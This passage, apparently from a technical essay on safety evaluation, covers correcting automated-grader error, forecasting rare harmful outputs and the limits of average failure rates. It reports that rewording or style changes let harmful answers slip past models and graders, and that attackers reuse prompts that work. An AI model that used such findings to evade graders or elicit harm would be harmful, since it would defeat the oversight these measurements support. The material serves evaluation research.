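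Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the failure rate people found in the responses they checked. It then adjusts that rate by a fraction of the difference between the automated grader's failure rate on all the responses and its rate on the checked ones. With the best fraction, the standard error in the example is 0.20 points. PPI++ needs people to check a representative sample of the traffic, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction can use error rates from a test set with many more failures. Landesberg and Narayan tested this advantage by changing only the share of good responses in the data used to calibrate the grader. The bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed below 0.007 on average, while that of their own method reached 0.14.

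Uncertainty about the grader can also change a release decision. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test of whether a model's true failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose that limit is 1%, the automated grader marks 1.53% of 10,000 responses as failures, and people have checked the grader on 1,000 acceptable responses and 100 failures. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the model would pass, because the reported rate would only have to be below 1.67%. Because the error rates are estimated from those checks, the reported rate has to be below 1.33%, and the model doesn't pass.

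### When the grader's error rates change

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often on the checked responses and on the traffic. The table shows what happens in the example if the false positive rate measured on test prompts is 1% but the rate in the traffic is different.

| False positive rate in the traffic | Reported failure rate | After correction with 1% |
|---|---|---|
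| 0.5% | 1.03% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1.53% | 0.59% |
| 2% | 2.52% | 1.71% |

A change of half a percentage point is enough to bring the corrected rate close to zero. Sensitivity has less effect. If it were 60% in the traffic instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.39%.

Such changes are likely because test prompts often lead to borderline responses, which are harder to grade than a recipe or a spreadsheet formula. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety graders with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, often falling close to chance. People had labelled only responses that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, so the accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, but the variation suggests that error rates measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues,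 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could raise the share of harmful responses that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points.

Correcting for grader error is even riskier when comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that if the grader's error rates differ between the models, using one set of rates for both creates a bias that grows in proportion to $1/(t-f)$. On biology questions from a multiple-choice benchmark, one grader had a $t-f$ of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using shared error rates on these questions could identify the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence.

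If the grader's error rates differ between kinds of prompt but are stable within each kind, the developer can correct the failure rate for each kind before standardising. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do something similar with groups based on the grader's confidence. They estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested.

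The developer in the example could use a simpler remedy and have people check every response that the grader flags in a random sample of traffic. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader would flag about 153, and people would confirm about 53 of those as failures. Dividing 53 by the grader's sensitivity gives an estimate of 59 failures, or 0.59%, with a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points if the sensitivity is known. Checking the flagged responses removes false positives from the estimate, but it still relies on the sensitivity to account for failures the grader misses.

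A failure rate can't be corrected if the check misses almost all failures, because a reported rate of zero is then compatible with nearly any true rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automated check that could block a release flagged nothing, while human reviewers found 23 defects. The language model grading the conversations had often described such defects in its notes, but the check didn't use those notes and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

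### Forecasting failures the test never produced

A test with no failures still contains some information about rare ones, because language models choose their responses partly at random. A prompt that gets a safe response once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful response on any one try the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones among many more prompts.

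Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to follow a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the highest probability is $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so the forecast can depend heavily on which prompts the test happened to include.

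They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Based on a test of 900 prompts, forecasts for 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

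The method needs an elicitation probability for each test prompt, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often, sample $k$ responses $y_j$ from that version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

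$$\hat Q(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_j \mid x)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(y_j \mid x)}\,h(y_j),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. This is the density ratio from earlier, applied to responses instead of prompts, and it has the same overlap condition: the unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful response that the original can. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments used small open models.

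Pernice and Aranguri report a saving of up to 30 times on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. They blend the model with a version that no longer refuses requests, measure how often various blends comply, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. Their main test was whether the method could separate prompts that got a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never did, so the saving may differ when the goal is to estimate the failure rate itself.

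Both forecasting across prompts and importance sampling need the right distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Angell and colleagues use fixed collections of prompts. They found that Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance after a harmless-looking rewording. Two prompts on the same topic, in the same language and of similar length can therefore have very different failure rates.

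Repeated sampling can't replace a larger set of prompts either. If the model fails on every ordinary prompt 0.5% of the time, sampling 100 responses to each of the 200 prompts cuts the standard error by a factor of ten. If it always fails on one ordinary prompt in 200 and never on the others, the extra responses add nothing. Real models are somewhere in between, and the developer can find out where by sampling a few prompts repeatedly. To estimate an average failure rate, the developer can then replace $Y$ in the standardisation formulas with each prompt's estimated failure probability. Neither method can make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test.

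### Are averages the wrong target for catastrophic failures?

A failure rate gives equal weight to a rude reply and working instructions for a weapon, unless the developer measures them separately. Even a separate rate may be of little use for weapon instructions, where a single failure can be catastrophic, as Jones and colleagues point out. If a model gave such instructions once in 100 million prompts, a service with a billion prompts a day would produce ten cases daily. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million, the developer would need to test about 300 million random prompts without a failure.

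Attackers also change the distribution of prompts that the average is taken over, because they search for prompts that work, then repeat and share them. If a prompt has a 28% chance of producing a harmful answer, ten tries will produce at least one harmful answer 96% of the time, however rare that prompt was in last month's traffic.

The usual reply is that rates and stress tests measure different things. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* describes adversarial testing as a search for worst-case failures on particular prompts, not an estimate of how often failures occur. Jones and colleagues add that an optimised search can find failures too rare to occur in use and, by searching in the wrong place, can miss failures that do occur. A clean result on difficult prompts also doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, as GPT-5.4's results for non-violent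 wrongdoing showed.

This reply justifies measuring rates, but it doesn't justify releasing a model because its average failure rate is low when one failure could kill many people. To make that decision, the developer needs to know whether a capable attacker can get the dangerous answer and how much effort it takes. A standardised rate is more useful for harms that accumulate, such as harassment or wrong medical advice, where halving the number of failures roughly halves the damage.
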